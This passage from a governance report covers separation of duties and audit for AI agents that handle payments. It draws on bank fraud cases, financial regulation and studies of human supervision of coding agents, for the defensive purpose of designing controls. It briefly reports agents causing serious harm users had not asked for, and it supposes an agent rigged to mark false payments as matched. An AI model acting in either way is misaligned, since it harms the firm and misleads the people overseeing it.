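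It is less clear how much the regime has improved banks' behaviour. In the PRA's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individuals' conduct. But those firms were answering their regulator, and the survey could not show whether the regime had prevented any failures.

For agents, the named person should be accountable for a whole activity, not just one piece of software. If one manager owns the agent that updates supplier records and another owns the agent that pays invoices, nobody is accountable for the two together, and a fraudster's account number can be added by the first agent and paid by the second. The large firm's finance director should therefore answer for supplier payments as a whole, while the head of accounts payable answers for the invoice agent.

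The named person may become a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A head of accounts payable who owns an agent would be in that position if the risk function set the limits, engineering chose the model and the owner merely signed. It is fair to hold an owner accountable only if they can see the agent's records, refuse a new version, lower its limits and stop it. None of these powers lets the owner move money or hide a loss.

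### Three lines of defence for one agent

The table places the large firm's staff in the three lines of defence.

| Line | Person | Reports to | Who sets pay and budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Head of accounts payable, the agent's owner | Finance director | Finance director |
| First | Automation engineer | Head of engineering | Head of engineering |
| First | Payments supervisor | Finance director | Finance director |
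| First | Treasury analyst | Treasurer | Treasurer |
| Second | Operational risk analyst | Head of risk | Head of risk |
| Second | Head of risk | Chief executive and the board's risk committee | Risk committee, on the chief executive's proposal |
| Third | Head of internal audit | Board's audit committee | Audit committee |

The payments supervisor and the treasury analyst check the agent's work every day, but they belong to the first line because they help run payments. The payments supervisor should not report to the agent's owner, because the owner wants the queue cleared.

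Pay matters as much as the reporting line. If the risk analyst's bonus depended on how many invoices the firm paid on time, the analyst would lose money by stopping the agent. UK and EU rules for banks require the pay of control staff to be independent of the results of the business they oversee. Budgets can also weaken a control, as happened when Allfirst refused to pay for a separate data feed. The head of risk should be able to buy data, tests and engineers' time without asking the department that owns the agent.

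The second line is less independent here than the table suggests. The risk function sets the agent's limits, runs the logging service and follows up alerts, so it operates several of the controls it is supposed to oversee. That is reasonable, because the owner and the engineer can't do these jobs, but internal audit then has to examine the risk function as closely as it examines accounts payable.

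Internal auditors should choose their own sample of payments, get the statements from the bank and check whether each closed alert has outside evidence behind it. They should also check that the tester and the approver of each release were different people. They should not approve releases, because they would later be auditing their own decisions. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, auditors may not give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An auditor who helped design the agent's controls therefore has to leave the next audit to a colleague.

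If internal audit uses its own AI agent to read every payment, that agent should have read-only access to records, and the automation engineer should have no access to the agent.

In the three-person firm, the outside accountant does the second line's work, so a different accountant should do any yearly audit. If the director also owns the firm, the director reports to nobody, so the audit mainly protects the director from mistakes and from misconduct by the other two. It also gives the bank or a lender some assurance about the director.

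### Does the second line know enough to object?

The same parliamentary commission that led to the Senior Managers Regime strongly criticised the three lines of defence. It said they had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security", blurred responsibilities and left risk, compliance and audit staff without the status to challenge the people making money. In a 2015 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which trains bank supervisors, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto wrote that the first line has incentives to take risks, the second line often lacks independence and skill, and internal audit may assess risks inadequately.

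JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had most of these weaknesses. With AI agents, the gap in knowledge between risk analysts and engineers is probably wider. An operational risk analyst can usually understand an invoice, but may not know that searching a collection of documents can return different results for the same question, or that a vendor has replaced the model overnight. An engineer who doesn't want a delay can give an answer that the analyst can't check. The second line therefore needs at least one person who could have built the agent, paid accordingly. It also needs its own copy of the agent to experiment on.

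*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators in April 2026, describes "effective challenge" as coming from people with the expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get something changed. An organization can test its own reviewers against this definition. For example, if the risk analyst objects to a release on a Friday and the release goes ahead on Monday with no written answer, the analyst has no standing, even if the organization chart suggests otherwise.

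The Federal Reserve and the other regulators also hold that the quality of a model's validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on the reviewers' place in the organization. JPMorgan's experience partly supports this, since its reviewers were separate from the traders and still approved the faulty model. But structure still affects whether rigour lasts. A reviewer who reports to the builder may do excellent work for a year, then come under pressure when the builder's bonus depends on meeting a deadline.

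### Internal audit at AI developers

Companies that develop AI systems have the same problem on a larger scale, because their own staff decide whether a new model is safe to release. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that they borrow the banks' structure. Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks of their work, risk and compliance specialists would oversee them, and internal audit would report to the board. Schuett expects this to expose risks that no team covers, make existing safeguards work better and help the board oversee management.

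Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) argues specifically for the third line, internal audit. A model's dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and the board usually hears about them from the managers who want to release the model. An internal auditor could check whether the company's risk practices work, give the board more accurate information and receive reports from whistleblowers.

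Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognize a practice that doesn't work. That last condition is hard to meet because few people understand frontier models well enough to audit their developers, and many of those who do work for the developers. The proposal is based on practice in other industries, where banks with internal auditors have still failed. Barings' auditors had made the right recommendation six months before the bank failed. An auditor's finding needs a deadline and a route to the board if management ignores it.

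This structure has since appeared in European policy. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks developers of the most capable models to assign separate responsibility for owning, monitoring, overseeing and giving assurance on severe risks. It mentions internal audit as one way to provide that assurance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

Risk managers warn that the US is substituting banks' internal auditors for government supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence (Xiao, 2026, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*). When an examiner relies on a bank's internal auditor, there is one less check by someone the bank doesn't pay.

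### What the rules require

Some of the regimes below require organizations to separate duties for particular decisions, firms or systems, but none requires it for AI agents in general.

| Regime | Binding | Expected | Only suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, financial firms | Existing financial law | AI risk guidelines, from October 2027 and October 2028 | Industry toolkit of March 2026 |
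| US, banks | Laws against unsafe or unsound banking | No standard specific to agents | Model risk guidance, which leaves out agents; examiners' framework of November 2026 |
| US, listed companies | Yearly assessment of controls over financial reporting | Separation of incompatible duties, under the framework most companies use | Advice on applying it to agents |
| UK, banks | Senior Managers Regime; board's duty to provide for segregation | Model risk principles | Discussion papers on AI |
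| EU | AI Act for high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027; technology rules for financial firms | Banking supervisors' governance guidelines | Code of practice for AI developers |

**Singapore.** MAS, the central bank, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027. The parts on controls over an AI system's life cycle and on the firm's capability to manage AI take effect a year later.

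The first expectation in the guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is that the board and senior management oversee AI risks "with clear accountabilities" (Tan, 2026, *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*). A firm may decide how to meet the guidelines according to the nature and scale of its AI use. MAS guidelines are not law, and breaking one is not an offence, but MAS can consider compliance when it assesses a firm's risk. MAS therefore expects clear accountability but leaves the separation of an agent's duties to each firm's judgement. Tan also reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents. A toolkit that a group of financial firms developed with MAS already covers agents, but *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026) describes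 it as practical guidance.

The April 2026 guidance on model risk for US banks applies to statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it does not cover agents built on language models. It leaves banks to find suitable controls for agents through their ordinary risk management. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but the bank can still face action if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, introduced the guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) and announced that it would request information on how banks use AI agents. Such a request gathers views but does not create rules.

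On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its examiners that covers agents. The OCC (2026) tells examiners to consider the consequences of an agent's failure before its sophistication, since a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. One of the framework's six pillars covers who monitors an agent and who is accountable for it, and another includes internal audit and independent challenge.

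The wording of the OCC's supervisory framework is permissive throughout. A bank "may" name accountable executives and an owner for each use, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards. The framework still matters in practice. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, although they had not required specific practices. A bank that can't name an agent's owner may therefore struggle to answer examiners' questions.

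**Listed companies in the US.** The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is stricter and applies well beyond banks. Section 404 requires a listed company's management to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work, and the auditors of larger companies must give their own opinion. The chief executive and the finance chief personally certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Much like the UK regime, the Act holds named individuals accountable and divides tasks between people.

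The Act contains no general rule on segregating duties, so the requirement comes from the framework management uses for its assessment. Most companies use one from COSO, a group of accounting and auditing associations. Under it, management separates incompatible duties or, where it can't, adds another control. An agent that can create a supplier, approve its invoice and enter the payment may affect the accounts as much as a clerk with the same access. If that access leaves a reasonable possibility of a large error that nobody would catch in time, the company has a material weakness and can't report that its controls are effective. These rules concern financial reporting, so they may not cover an agent that deletes customers' files by mistake.

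In the UK, the Senior Managers Regime is binding, as is a Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) rule that makes a bank's board accountable for governance arrangements, including segregation of duties. Neither has provisions specific to AI agents. The PRA also expects banks that use their own models to calculate capital to make a senior manager responsible for model risk. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about the AI their firms use. The request was sensible because the regime's "reasonable steps" standard is hard to interpret when a manager can't inspect the model.

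The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or rank job applicants. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agent that only pays invoices normally doesn't count as high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to it.

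The Act has one rule that resembles maker-checker. When a high-risk system identifies people remotely from their biometric data, for example by matching faces on a camera against a list, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The two people don't have to be independent of the system's operation, and the Act's introductory text allows the person operating the system to be one of them.

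The EU AI Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight and two-person checks, were due to apply in August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

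Financial firms in the EU face a stricter requirement under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and isn't specific to AI. It requires most of them to keep technology risk management, control functions and internal audit separate, under the three lines of defence or a similar model. Detailed rules under the act require whoever approves a system change to be independent of those who request and carry it out, and forbid combinations of access rights that someone could use to get around controls. Because an agent is software with access rights, a bank would struggle to justify letting one engineer both rewrite an invoice agent's instructions and approve the new version. This is the closest of the regimes to a binding separation rule for agents, but it covers only finance.

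### Agents bought from a vendor

An organization that buys an AI agent remains responsible for it, even though the vendor does some of the work. Under the Singapore guidelines, a financial firm will be accountable for AI in its services even if a third party develops or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). US bank regulators apply the same principle to outsourcing in general. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its outsourcing adequately.

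| Duty | What the vendor can do | What the firm has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Define the mandate | Explain what the product can do | Decide what it may do |
| Build | Write and update the software | Control its own prompts and settings |
| Grant credentials | Nothing | Issue and cancel every credential |
| Approve a version | Supply test results and a list of changes | Run its own tests and decide |
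| Approve payments | Provide the approval screen | Make the decision |
| Record | Store a log | Hold a copy that the vendor can't change |
| Reconcile | Nothing | Compare payments with the bank's statement |
| Monitor and stop | Report faults | Follow up alerts and stop the agent without the vendor's help |
| Investigate | Supply evidence | Lead the investigation |

A vendor that sells both the agent and the dashboard that monitors it has conflicting duties. Even staff with no wish to deceive anyone will tend to fix a fault before they report it. The firm deploying the agent should get its alerts from its own payment system or buy the monitoring from another vendor.

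Vendors often refuse to show customers their code or training data. The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators accept this for ordinary models, but still advise banks to have the product validated, by their own staff or outsiders, and to keep comparing its results with what happened. The same checks work for agents, because a firm can find out that an agent misses duplicate invoices without seeing the model's code.

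Many vendors offer an independent auditor's report on their controls. For services that affect a customer's accounts, American auditors call this a SOC 1 report. It is useful, but the vendor chooses what it covers and pays for it, and it describes a period that has already ended. If the report runs to September and the vendor changes the model in October, the report does not cover the agent the firm now uses. The report also lists controls that the vendor assumes its customers operate, such as removing the access of staff who leave. Customers tend to file the report without reading that list, and then neither company operates those controls.

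The vendor may also depend on other companies. An invoice agent from a small software company probably runs on a large AI developer's model and a third company's servers. The contract should name these suppliers, require notice before any of them changes something that affects the agent, and let the firm export its logs and obtain evidence after an incident. TSB's case suggests asking for facts, such as last week's test results, rather than a letter promising that everything will be ready.

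A firm of three people has little chance of negotiating any of this, but it can still decide what the agent is able to do. If the vendor won't give notice of updates, the director can let the agent prepare payments but keep the bank credential out of its reach. If an update then changes the agent's behavior, the agent may propose strange payments but can't make them.

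## How the separation erodes and how to test it

Erosion is the gradual loss of real separation while the written rules stay the same. A firm can divide an agent's duties correctly at launch and find two years later that one engineer controls a payment from beginning to end, even though nobody has changed the conflict matrix. This usually happens through small changes, and rarely because someone decides to drop a control. Someone needs extra access for a week, or staff switch off part of a check because it raises too many false alarms, and each change looks reasonable compared with the one before.

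Two studies of fatal accidents gave this process its best-known names. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) popularized one of them, "normalization of deviance". NASA kept launching the space shuttle despite repeated damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, until Challenger exploded in January 1986. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the engineers' fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan blames a mistake that built up in small steps, not misconduct. Managers reviewed the evidence each time, but they compared the damage with what they had accepted before rather than with the original standard.

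In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook (2002) examines the accidental shootdown of two US Army helicopters by two US fighter jets over northern Iraq in April 1994, which killed all 26 people aboard the helicopters. He calls the slow separation of practice from written procedure "practical drift".

An organization with agents can suffer from both. If the owner and the head of risk keep approving small increases in the agent's limits, the deviance passes through official reviews, as it did at NASA. If the payments supervisor stops phoning suppliers about new bank accounts because the calls never turn up a problem, the practice changes while the procedure stays in the manual.

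### UBS

In September 2011 the Swiss bank UBS discovered that Kweku Adoboli, a trader on its exchange-traded funds desk in London, had lost $2.3 billion in unauthorized trades. Adoboli had worked in the bank's back office before he became a trader, so he knew how its staff checked trades. He hid his bets by entering false trades that seemed to offset them and by recording real trades late. According to the *Final Notice* (2012) from the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, he began hiding his bets on a much smaller scale in December 2008.

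UBS had separated the desk from its Operations division, which confirmed and reconciled trades. But Operations staff saw their job as helping the traders. When two records didn't match, they cleared the difference using the trader's explanation without questioning it. Some middle-office staff hoped to become traders, which may have made them more accommodating, although the investigation did not examine individuals. The desk also had a reputation for producing mismatches, so junior staff expected them and did not report them to managers.

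In April 2011 a reorganization moved the desk's supervision from London to New York, but reports of cancelled, amended and late trades in the funds kept going to the old supervisor. FINMA's *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), a summary by the Swiss regulator, adds that he received and acknowledged warnings even though he was no longer responsible for the desk. The equivalent report for futures did not work until 26 August, and after that it went only to the traders whose trades it covered. Another important control report did not appear for several months, and nobody noticed.

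Meanwhile the desk seemed to be doing well. Its revenue rose from $9 million in all of 2010 to $21 million in the first quarter of 2011, and stood at $52 million by the second. Managers expected some growth because they had raised the desk's limits, but revenue grew several times as much as the limits, and they did not ask how. The desk then broke its limits four times between 23 June and 15 July. On one of those occasions, Adoboli told his manager that he had made $6 million on a position of more than $200 million, at least twice what the desk was allowed to hold. According to FINMA, the manager congratulated him and only later reminded him that he needed permission. UBS had also given him pay rises and bonuses despite repeated breaches of its rules.

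By August the mismatches were very large. That month Adoboli asked finance staff to suspend a total of $1.6 billion from the desk's profit and loss figures, and a junior controller did not challenge him adequately. On 24 August, three weeks before UBS discovered the fraud, a committee discussed an unexplained difference of 209 million Swiss francs and concluded that no money was at risk.

After Kerviel's losses at Société Générale in 2008, UBS's operational risk staff reviewed the bank's defences against unauthorized trading. They found that control staff did not challenge traders enough, and they suggested a separate review of the exchange-traded funds business. A follow-up in December 2010 concluded that training and communication had dealt with the first problem and that a recent audit made the separate review unnecessary.

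In June 2010, internal auditors had also found that UBS did not ensure that desk supervisors always received the reports they needed. They graded this as a medium risk, so they could close the issue on documentary evidence of a fix without testing whether the reports arrived. They did so, and the following year the reports went to the wrong supervisor. Barings' managers had ignored their auditors' warning, while UBS responded to its auditors but did not confirm that the fix worked.

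### Macquarie

The same pattern appeared a decade later at the London branch of the Australian bank Macquarie. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a relatively junior metals and bulk commodities trader who recorded 426 false trades over 20 months from June 2020 to hide his losses. Closing his positions cost the bank about $57.8 million.

Finance staff had to question backdated trades only if the trades' net effect on profit was more than $50,000. They told the trader about this threshold, and he stayed below it by creating false trades that offset each other. Like Allfirst, the bank took some of its market prices from the trader it was checking, and he falsified 46 of the quotes he supplied.

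Macquarie had a weekly report of cancelled, amended and backdated trades. Between June 2020 and December 2021, one trader accounted for 9,269 of his desk's 13,311 entries (70%), and his supervisors did not notice. The spreadsheet ran to thousands of lines, so they relied on a summary at the top, and the bank's rules kept the type of trade he was falsifying from standing out there. The bank had made those rules because it believed a daily reconciliation already covered such trades. But the reconciliation skipped any trade with a future clearing date, so he kept moving the date forward.

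A committee approved these rules provisionally in November 2020, while it still had questions about the reconciliation. It was supposed to meet every quarter but did not. At least one operations employee knew by November 2021 that the trader was using future clearing dates, but Macquarie discovered the fraud only three months later, when a routine report showed that he had exceeded a limit.

Outside reviewers had criticized Macquarie's controls before the false trades began, and the bank had started a project to improve them. The project had few dedicated staff, and internal auditors did not formally examine it until September 2021. The FCA thinks the bank would probably have found the false trades much earlier if it had given the fixes adequate priority.

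### How it happens with agents

People who change jobs within an organization often keep access they no longer need, because the old department has little reason to cancel it. Suppose the large firm's automation engineer joins the finance systems team and starts approving releases. If the engineer keeps the login for changing the invoice agent, one person can both write and approve a new version, even though the organization chart still shows two departments. The same can happen with agents. If an agent that used to update delivery records is reassigned to paying invoices and keeps its old permissions, it can create the delivery records that justify its own payments.

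Temporary exceptions also tend to stay, like Macquarie's provisional rules. For an agent, the exception may be one line in a settings file. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run a programming language, which gives it almost as much freedom because it can write a program to do the rest. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A developer who adds such a rule to finish one task has no obvious time to remove it.

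Good results make people more trusting, as Adoboli's profits did. Suppose the invoice agent goes three months without a known error, its owner asks to raise the £10,000 limit on a single payment by 20%, and the head of risk agrees. If this happens every quarter, the limit reaches about £43,000 after two years, which nobody would have approved at the start. Each request should therefore show the original limit beside the current one. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that has never paid more than £10,000 hasn't shown how it handles a £40,000 invoice, and a lack of known errors may mean that the checks have stopped finding them.

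Even if nobody has weakened a check, it can fail because the supervisor has too much to review. The invoice agent's limit of 100 payments a day keeps the supervisor's queue short only while no other agent uses the queue. If two more departments send their agents' payments to the same supervisor, the queue can triple while every agent stays within its mandate. Macquarie's supervisors coped with their thousands of lines by reading a summary, as most people would. The agent's owner or builder should not decide what a summary leaves out, because that decision determines much of what the supervisor checks.

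Approval can also become a habit. *Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in the first seven months of 2025. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date, which should have mattered more if the agents had simply improved. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had probably not become more lenient in general. Habit is therefore the likelier explanation, but the study didn't measure the code's quality, so it can't rule out that reviewers approved more and commented less because the code was better.

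An agent that uses an employee's login, as Amazon's coding agent did, also gets any access the employee is given later. Suppose a treasury analyst uses their own login to set up an agent that downloads bank statements. A year later, the analyst covers for a manager and gains the authority to release payments. The agent gains it too, although nobody has tested or approved it for payments.

Finally, an agent keeps running after its owner leaves, so a firm may not notice the gap as quickly as it would if its only payroll clerk resigned and nobody got paid. The agent's alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads or to a former manager, as at UBS. Naming a successor in the register doesn't solve this if the successor never looks at the agent. A new owner should have to compare the mandate with the agent's current permissions and exceptions, and sign it again within a month.

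### Do experienced users take less care?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest study of how people's supervision of agents changes, draws on millions of interactions. It found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. This difference is the opposite of what we would expect if experienced users were simply paying less attention. Anthropic concludes that they have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled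 between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The same figures can also be read less favorably. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that new users approve each step partly because the default settings require it. People who dislike the agent also stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

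Later evidence somewhat supports moving away from step-by-step approval, provided that something replaces it. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those where an automated check reviewed actions. Users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

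Monitoring an agent's work as a whole, instead of approving each action, makes sense for software because a developer can test the result and often restore the old version. It suits payments much less well. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and in that time an agent can send a transfer that the firm can't recover, so the payments supervisor should keep approving large payments one at a time. Approval and interruption rates also don't measure whether the supervisor would still notice an error.

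### Tests a reviewer can run

Someone not involved in the work should run the tests, which in the large firm means internal audit. UBS evaluated its operational risks largely through a yearly self-assessment by traders and the staff who controlled them. The table uses invented figures to show what erosion might look like for the invoice agent when every written rule is the same in both columns.

| Measure | First six months | Next six months |
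|---|---|---|
| People who hold two duties marked "never" in the matrix | 0 | 2 |
| Exceptions past their original end date | 0 of 3 | 6 of 11 |
| Payments approved | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Median time per approval | 2 minutes 10 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Alerts closed by the owner, or on the owner's word | 2% | 35% |
| Planted errors caught | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

To find overlapping roles, the auditor gets a list of permissions from every system the agent touches, including the bank's, and works out which duties each person can perform, whether directly or through agents and shared accounts. The auditor then compares the result with the conflict matrix. A list from one day can miss temporary access granted on another, so the auditor also needs the log of permission changes. Neither record will show that two colleagues share a password or that an approver signs whatever a friend proposes.

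**Age of exceptions.** The auditor should measure an exception's age from the day it was first granted, because otherwise a monthly renewal makes it look new. The auditor should also search the agents' settings files, since the official register contains only the exceptions that people recorded. Age is a poor measure of risk, because a two-year-old exception that lets the agent pay the water company without a purchase order may be harmless, while one granted last week may be allowing fraud. If an old exception is harmless, the owner and the risk function can write it into the mandate.

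**Approval rate and time** are most useful as trends for each reviewer. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends a second look at long unbroken runs of approvals, but some long runs are normal. If 1% of payments are wrong, a perfect reviewer has about a 37% chance of approving any given 100 payments in a row, and a less than 1% chance of approving 500. A run of 500 therefore deserves attention unless the agent has become more accurate.

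Review time is easy to mismeasure. The code reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 even as they commented less, probably because submissions waited longer in the queue. Timing should start when the supervisor opens a payment. This still measures only how long the payment was on the screen, and a supervisor who knows about the timing can leave the payment open without reviewing it.

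**Alerts closed by the owner.** The owner should close no alerts, so any count above zero needs an explanation. But this count would have missed the problem at UBS, where control staff often cleared the differences after Adoboli gave them a reason. The auditor should also pick closed alerts at random, read the evidence and count those closed with no evidence beyond the owner's or engineer's explanation. This test can't reveal an alert that never went off, so the firm also needs a list of the reports it expects each week and someone outside the department to ask about any that don't arrive. With such a list, UBS could have discovered that a control report was missing within days.

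If a test finds a problem and the department fixes it, the auditor has to run the same test again. A memo stating that supervisors now receive their reports is not enough, although UBS's auditors could accept that kind of evidence in 2010.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to test whether a supervisor still notices mistakes is to plant some. The auditor puts false payments into the supervisor's queue, such as an invoice with a changed account number or an order for goods that never arrived, and counts how many the supervisor stops.

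Suppose the auditor plants 60 errors over a year and the supervisor catches all of them. The supervisor could still miss errors at other times. If the supervisor misses each planted error independently with probability *p*, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. A supervisor who misses 5% of errors would therefore get a perfect score about 4.6% of the time.

To find the highest miss rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence, the auditor sets the chance of a perfect score to 5% and solves for *p*:

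(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the true miss rate could still be about 5%. In the busier firm, where agents propose 400 payments a day and 1% are wrong, a supervisor who reviewed them all would face about 80 wrong payments in 20 working days and, at a 5% miss rate, would let four through. When a supervisor catches every planted error, dividing three by the number of planted errors gives a quick approximation of how high the miss rate could still be.

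| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A larger test gives a more precise estimate, but spreading it over a longer period can hide erosion. In the invented example above, the supervisor caught 30 of 30 in the first half of the year and 24 of 30 in the second. The total for the year is 54 of 60, or 90%, which looks acceptable. But if the supervisor's care had not changed, there would be only about a 1% chance of all six misses falling in the second half. The auditor should look at the order of the misses as well as the total.

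A good score applies only to the kinds of error tested. A supervisor may catch every changed account number and still approve a plausible invoice for consultancy that nobody provided. The auditor should base some of the planted errors on real failures at other firms and change the types regularly. Planting too many errors also distorts the result, because people who find a false payment every hour will look harder than usual. Five a month among the invoice agent's roughly 2,000 payments would probably not have that effect.

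The test needs its own separation of duties. Someone who can put false invoices into the queue could keep the money from one that is paid and claim it was a test. Before the test starts, the auditor should give a sealed list of the planted payments to a colleague who can't create them. The bank or the payment system should block every payment on that list after the supervisor's decision, and the colleague should confirm that none went out. The automation engineer must not know which payments are false, because he or she could make the agent flag them.

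The auditor should also let a few planted errors continue past the supervisor, as records with no money behind them, to see whether the treasury analyst finds them in the reconciliation. A firm can tolerate its supervisor missing 20% of errors if the analyst finds nearly all of those the next day, but not if the analyst assumes that the supervisor has already checked.

### Two weeks away

Banks have an older test, which is mandatory leave. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996, revised 2025) calls for banks to keep employees in sensitive positions away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The Federal Reserve issued it after several large trading losses, reasoning that most frauds need the offender's constant presence, for example to answer a question about a false trade or to replace one that is about to expire.

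During the absence, the bank must cut off the employee's remote access, and nobody may carry out the employee's instructions. Above all, someone else must do the employee's daily work, because doing that work brings unusual activity to light. The absence should last long enough for all pending transactions to clear. Managers may grant exceptions, but they should document each one and tell internal audit. The Federal Reserve also says that smaller banks might rotate people's assignments continuously instead of requiring leave, and that no single control is enough to prevent fraud.

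For the invoice agent, the rule should apply to the owner and the engineer at different times. While one of them is away, the access administrator suspends all of that person's logins, and a deputy reads the agent's referrals, answers suppliers' complaints and handles failed payments. The deputy may discover that the owner has been correcting the same supplier's invoices by hand every morning. The firm needs to know about this whether it is fraud or a fault that the owner was too busy to report.

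The leave rule works on a dishonest clerk because the clerk cannot keep hiding the theft while on holiday. An agent that an engineer has rigged can go on marking a false payment as matched every night while the engineer is away, so the agent has to be taken out of service too. For those two weeks, the installer could replace it with a fresh copy of the last version that an independent tester examined, without the usual agent's stored memory, while clerks process a random sample of invoices by hand. Any mismatches that the usual agent never reported would give the investigator a place to start. The ban on relayed instructions also has to cover software, including scheduled jobs the engineer set up before leaving and other agents that still act with the engineer's credentials.

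Two weeks may also be too short. If suppliers have 30-day payment terms, an unpaid one may not complain until the owner is back. A firm should base the length of the absence on its slowest ordinary transaction, as the Federal Reserve's wording implies, or have the deputy contact a sample of suppliers during the absence.

In the three-person firm, the outside accountant can take over the bookkeeper's work for two weeks, which costs money but gives the accountant a close look at the records. Rotation is cheaper, but if the bookkeeper and the operations manager swap jobs for a month and both keep their old logins, each can change the agent and reconcile its payments. The firm has to remove the old access on the day of the swap, and nobody should reconcile payments from a period in which they controlled the agent.

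An owner's absence reveals only what the owner has to attend to regularly. An absence in August will not reveal a one-time false invoice that the agent paid in March. A deputy who follows the owner's notes too closely may also repeat the irregular steps without recognizing them, so the deputy should work from the mandate and the written procedure, and list everything that doesn't work when done that way.
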